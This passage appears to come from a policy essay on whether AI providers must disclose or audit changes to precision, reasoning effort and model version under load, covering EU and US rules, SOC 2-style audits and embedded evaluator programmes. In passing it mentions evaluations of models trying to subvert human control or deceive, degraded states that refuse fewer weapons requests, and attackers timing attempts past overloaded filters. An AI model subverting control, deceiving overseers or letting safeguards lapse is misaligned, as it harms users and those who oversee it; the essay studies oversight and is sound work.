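The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, including evaluation results, and keep it up to date. The required contents include the model's architecture and number of parameters, but not the precision or reasoning effort users get. Developers of the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents, which involve harm such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure. A month of slightly worse code would not lead to such an incident, though the doctor's wrong answer could.

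The Act's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, comes closer to addressing serving conditions. Signatories agree to evaluate models with tools and scaffolds that match the expected use, and to repeat lighter tests during the model's life. They also agree to update their risk report if a change materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks. One of the Code's examples of such a change is an increase in the computing power used to produce answers. A cut in precision or effort usually makes a model less capable, so it would matter under the Code mainly if it weakened refusals or another safeguard.

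A host that quantizes someone else's open model will usually not have these duties. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its developer if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, but quantization takes a tiny fraction of that.

The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, which include some medical and recruitment tools. These must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and "perform consistently" throughout their life, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. But these duties fall on the company that provides the tool, which may not know when its host is overloaded. The Act requires suppliers to agree in writing to give that company the information and technical access it needs. This agreement would be a natural place to require suppliers to notify the company of serving states.

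California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained very large models, so it doesn't cover independent hosts or resellers. A developer must publish a report before it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit of whether a company follows its safety framework would cover the serving system only if the framework does, so a developer that wanted its serving system audited could include its serving states in the framework.

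On a plain reading of these rules, four possible changes would probably have these consequences:

| Change | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | Consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit cache with no measurable loss | None | None | None |
| Lower effort that costs 10 points on hard tasks | None | None | Possible claim if the advertising promised more |
| Undisclosed switch to a weaker model at busy times | None, unless it weakens safeguards | None, unless it weakens safeguards | Strong claim if the seller named the better model |
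| Busy-hour version that helps far more people who ask about weapons | New risk assessment and an updated report | Possibly a new report | Unlikely to apply |

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could break that rule by publishing the refusal rate of its full-precision model while knowing that the version it served at busy hours refused far fewer dangerous requests.

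### Auditing a snapshot and auditing a service

Outside testing before release usually covers a saved version of the model. Outside assessors of OpenAI's o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to the company's answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that some assessors tested models with and without safeguards. Such an audit can certify how a particular version behaved with particular settings during the test, but it can't certify what customers will get six months later when demand is high.

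The contracts can also make it harder to compare the public endpoint with answers saved before release. OpenAI's sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models, "including versions and snapshots thereof", as confidential. If an assessor tested an early checkpoint and OpenAI released a later one, the assessor could not publish the saved answers without OpenAI's approval. Those answers would also be a poor reference because the two checkpoints would differ. An assessor should therefore save answers from the exact version that is released.

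Accountants who examine software companies already distinguish between a moment and a period. A SOC 2 Type 1 report assesses the design of a company's security and reliability controls on one date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. An audit of a running AI service would be closer to the second kind and would need several things:

- Access to the whole route a request takes, including the app, the gateway, the safety filters and any fallback model.
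- A list of every serving state, with its trigger, how often it ran and its test results. Microsoft's engineers already collect much of this for Bing's six product states.
- Notice when the provider adds a state or changes an existing one.
- Tests on days that the provider can't predict.

If an audit is announced in advance, the provider could add servers for that week and avoid entering a degraded state. Suppose the state normally occurs on 10% of days. An auditor who tests without warning throughout 29 days chosen at random over the year has a 95% chance of including at least one degraded day.

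The notice rule needs a threshold, or the auditor would hear about every software update. The rule could require notice of any state that loses more than two points on an agreed set of tests, however rarely it runs, and of any state that refuses noticeably fewer harmful requests. A limit on the average loss would miss a rare state that is very bad for the people who get it.

### What the embedded evaluators examine

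In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. Evaluators with this kind of access could answer most of the questions about serving that people outside the companies can't.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the six have company equipment and can use internal tools. They might well be able to examine serving logs, but Anthropic describes their task as risk assessment and doesn't mention the quality of the public service.

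METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how publication works under this kind of access. METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company and could publish its main conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Anthropic also gives compute information as an example of commercially sensitive information. A report on serving under load would contain a lot of it, so the public might get METR's conclusion with few of the figures behind it.

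In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups. OpenAI describes the focus as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*), which leaves out the systems that serve the public.

| Group | What it examines at OpenAI | Closest it comes to the public service |
|---|---|---|
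| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control | The use of models inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internal workings | No direct connection |
| METR | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and later the monitoring of models | Records from that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Tests on released models |

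Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months on training, evaluations and internal deployment. Findings about internal use might not apply to the public service, because staff may use a different configuration than customers do, as OpenAI's staff did before its Codex investigation.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but that restriction wouldn't stop it from reporting on a public endpoint. It can also ask for more access and publish what OpenAI refused. It could therefore extend the project slightly by asking whether the evaluations it is reviewing used the same effort and precision as the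 public service.

Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that reasoning gets shorter at busy times, Apollo would need either that confirmation or evidence such as logs or measurements to report it.

The limits on access have drawn criticism. Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported in December that the restrictions might keep Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion even on its own subject.

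These groups reasonably start with deception and loss of control, which could do far more harm than a few lost points of accuracy. But the subjects overlap, because a finding that a model behaves well at high effort may not hold for people who get the same model at low effort. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a dated four-week window at each of four developers, a format that would suit an audit of a running service. The window included the day Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, but the change was outside the report's subject because METR was assessing the risks from AI agents used inside the companies.

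### The case against disclosure

Providers have reasons to keep serving details private. Load figures and batch sizes could help competitors estimate a provider's costs and spare capacity. Anthropic also argues that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. If a provider announced that a safety filter was overloaded, for example, attackers would know when to try to get past it.

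Providers have a strong commercial reason to withhold raw capacity figures, but a weak one to withhold a description of what users get. Microsoft's figures for Bing's product states, Cloudflare's cache tests and Anthropic's postmortem show that a provider can explain changes in quality without publishing its total capacity. However, these companies chose what to reveal and presumably left out more sensitive details.

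Secrecy gives little protection against attackers, because they can often guess from slow responses that a service is busy. If a model refuses fewer dangerous requests in a degraded state, the provider should stop using that state or add another safeguard. A short delay in publishing makes sense while the provider fixes the problem. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. The case for delay is weaker for an ordinary loss of accuracy, because customers are relying on the answers in the meantime.

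Engineers may also need to move traffic within minutes during a surge, and waiting for an auditor's approval could turn a slowdown into an outage. If the provider tests and discloses its serving states in advance, engineers could switch between them without waiting for approval, and only a new state would require notice.

Continuous graded tests and access for auditors are expensive for a small host, but adding a few fields to a log is cheap.

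| Proposal | Burden on the provider | What customers would learn | What rivals or attackers could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement of which settings can change with load | Very low | Whether to test at busy times | Very little |
| Dated list of changes to precision, default effort and system prompts | Low | When to test again | How the provider saves computing power |
| Effort, context length and precision reported with each answer | Moderate | Whether a change affected their own request | Roughly when capacity is short |
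| Confidential logs and surprise tests for an auditor | High | The auditor's conclusions | Little, if the auditor keeps the data secure |
| Public record of load and serving states, minute by minute | High | Almost everything | Capacity, likely costs and the best times to attack |

The minute-by-minute record would reveal much more than customers need. The public statement and the list of changes offer the most benefit for the effort, and even small hosts could produce both. Large providers could add the per-answer fields and an auditor, since their faults affect far more people and they have more resources for the work.

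The public statement would also be more useful than a denial like "We never intentionally degrade our models", which does not rule out faults or changes to effort or prompts. A provider could instead write: "Load never changes the model version, precision, reasoning effort or context length that we apply to your request. If a fault causes such a change, we will report it within 30 days." Customers could test parts of that statement, and an auditor could check the rest against the logs. If the statement proved false, a court could examine a specific promise, as it did with "5x or 20x more usage".
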